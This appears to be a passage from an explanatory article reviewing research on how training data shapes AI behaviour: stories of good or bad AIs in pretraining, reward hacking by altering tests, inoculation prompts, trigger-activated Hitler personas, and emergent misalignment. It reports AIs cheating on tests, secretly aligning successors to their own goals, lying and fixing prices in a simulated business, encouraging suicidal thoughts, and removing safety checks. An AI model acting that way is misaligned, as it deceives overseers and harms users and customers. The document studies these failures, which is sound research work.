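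The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most documents about AI, including stories about evil machines, and replaced them with other text. The filter removed about 9 per cent of the documents. They trained the third and fourth models on ordinary text plus artificial documents, in which AIs behave badly for the third model and well for the fourth. These additions made up about 1 per cent of each model's training text.

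The researchers then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

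| What the model read | First group of questions | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most text about AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Bad AIs added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Good AIs added** | 9% | 6% |

This is the best causal evidence that accounts of AI affect what a model learns about how an AI behaves, because little else differed between the models. The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time on the first group, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding a tenth as many documents about good AIs at the very end of pre-training worked almost as well.

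The evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model worse is much weaker. With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the bad one half the time, so a score of 51 per cent doesn't show a preference for misconduct. The added documents made no difference to scores on the second group of questions. After post-training, the model trained on those documents behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily from a model that was trained on more examples of it.

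Removing text about AI reduced bad choices, which is some evidence that ordinary writing about AI has a bad influence. But the model trained without that text still chose badly in 22 to 31 per cent of cases. It may have learned about deceit and self-preservation from stories about people, or it may have been guessing on some questions.

The good examples may also have worked partly because they resembled the test. Each question in the first group had about 2,800 of them, and in many the AI considers a bad option before choosing the good one. The improvement on the second group makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised answers. They could still have learned to pick whichever option sounds more responsible, which is easier than behaving responsibly while carrying out a task.

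Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and a model's choices between two written options are weak evidence of how a more capable model would act. They also found that examples of good AI behaviour did not protect a model from turning broadly malicious when someone later trained it on narrowly bad behaviour.

### Permission to cheat

A model can also learn what sort of character it is from the behaviour that training rewards. Developers often reward a model when its code passes tests, and the model may learn to cheat, for example by altering the tests. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misconduct by 75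 to 90 per cent. Anthropic has begun to use this technique in training Claude.

Marks and colleagues compare the effect to a child acting in a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act. In the same way, cheating with permission doesn't suggest that the Assistant is dishonest.

Permission to cheat has something in common with time out. Friends who accept drink as an excuse don't conclude from one insult that the dinner guest is a boor, and permission likewise changes what the cheating implies about the model. But time out lets people behave worse while it lasts, whereas the model that had permission during training behaved better than it otherwise would have when Anthropic later tested it without that permission. The model also had no blame to escape, since the training rewarded cheating whether or not it was allowed.

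Dubiński and colleagues came closer to time out by testing what happens when the permission returns. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking questions, such as who its favourite composer was, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. When a question used the same unusual format as the training examples, these models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then trained new copies with the added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time it was included.

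These models resemble the people of Chichicastenango, who kept their dignity at ceremonies but quarrelled in the liquor shops. The people had learned to confine their quarrelling to that setting, so an observer who saw them only elsewhere would have missed it.

But drunk people usually keep to some limits, while the models' misconduct spread well beyond what anyone had permitted. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching or another legitimate purpose. It later gave malicious or bigoted answers to 7.1 per cent of questions unrelated to code when the user presented them as material for a class, and to almost none without that framing.

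Even a prohibition could act as the cue. In many cases, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought back the Hitler persona, although it forbids what the original instruction had asked for. The models seem to have reacted to familiar wording, much as Su and colleagues' models reacted to a trigger word. Time out couldn't work like that, because a drinker who hears that the excuse no longer counts has a reason to behave better.

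Anthropic's version may leave less of this behind, because its models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features help. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the model had written the wrong answers itself, it later gave malicious answers to 11.6 per cent of unrelated questions if the instruction was present, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written them. But they did not test the kind of reward-based training that Anthropic used, so their results don't show how often Anthropic's models would misbehave if told again that cheating was fine.

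### When a learned character acts

A character learned from text can still affect what a model does. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations when told to maximise profits in a simulated business. It may have been playing a ruthless trader, but the same behaviour in a real business would have overcharged customers.

Models can also drift away from the Assistant persona without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues found that this happened when users confided emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature, but hardly at all during coding. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. It did not do so when the researchers kept its activations close to the Assistant's.

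Misconduct of this kind may not appear when a researcher only asks the model questions. Wang and colleagues tested models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and none gave a malicious answer to any of the 44 questions. Yet these models were more likely than similar models to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, safety training on conversations eliminated misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the model had tasks to carry out.
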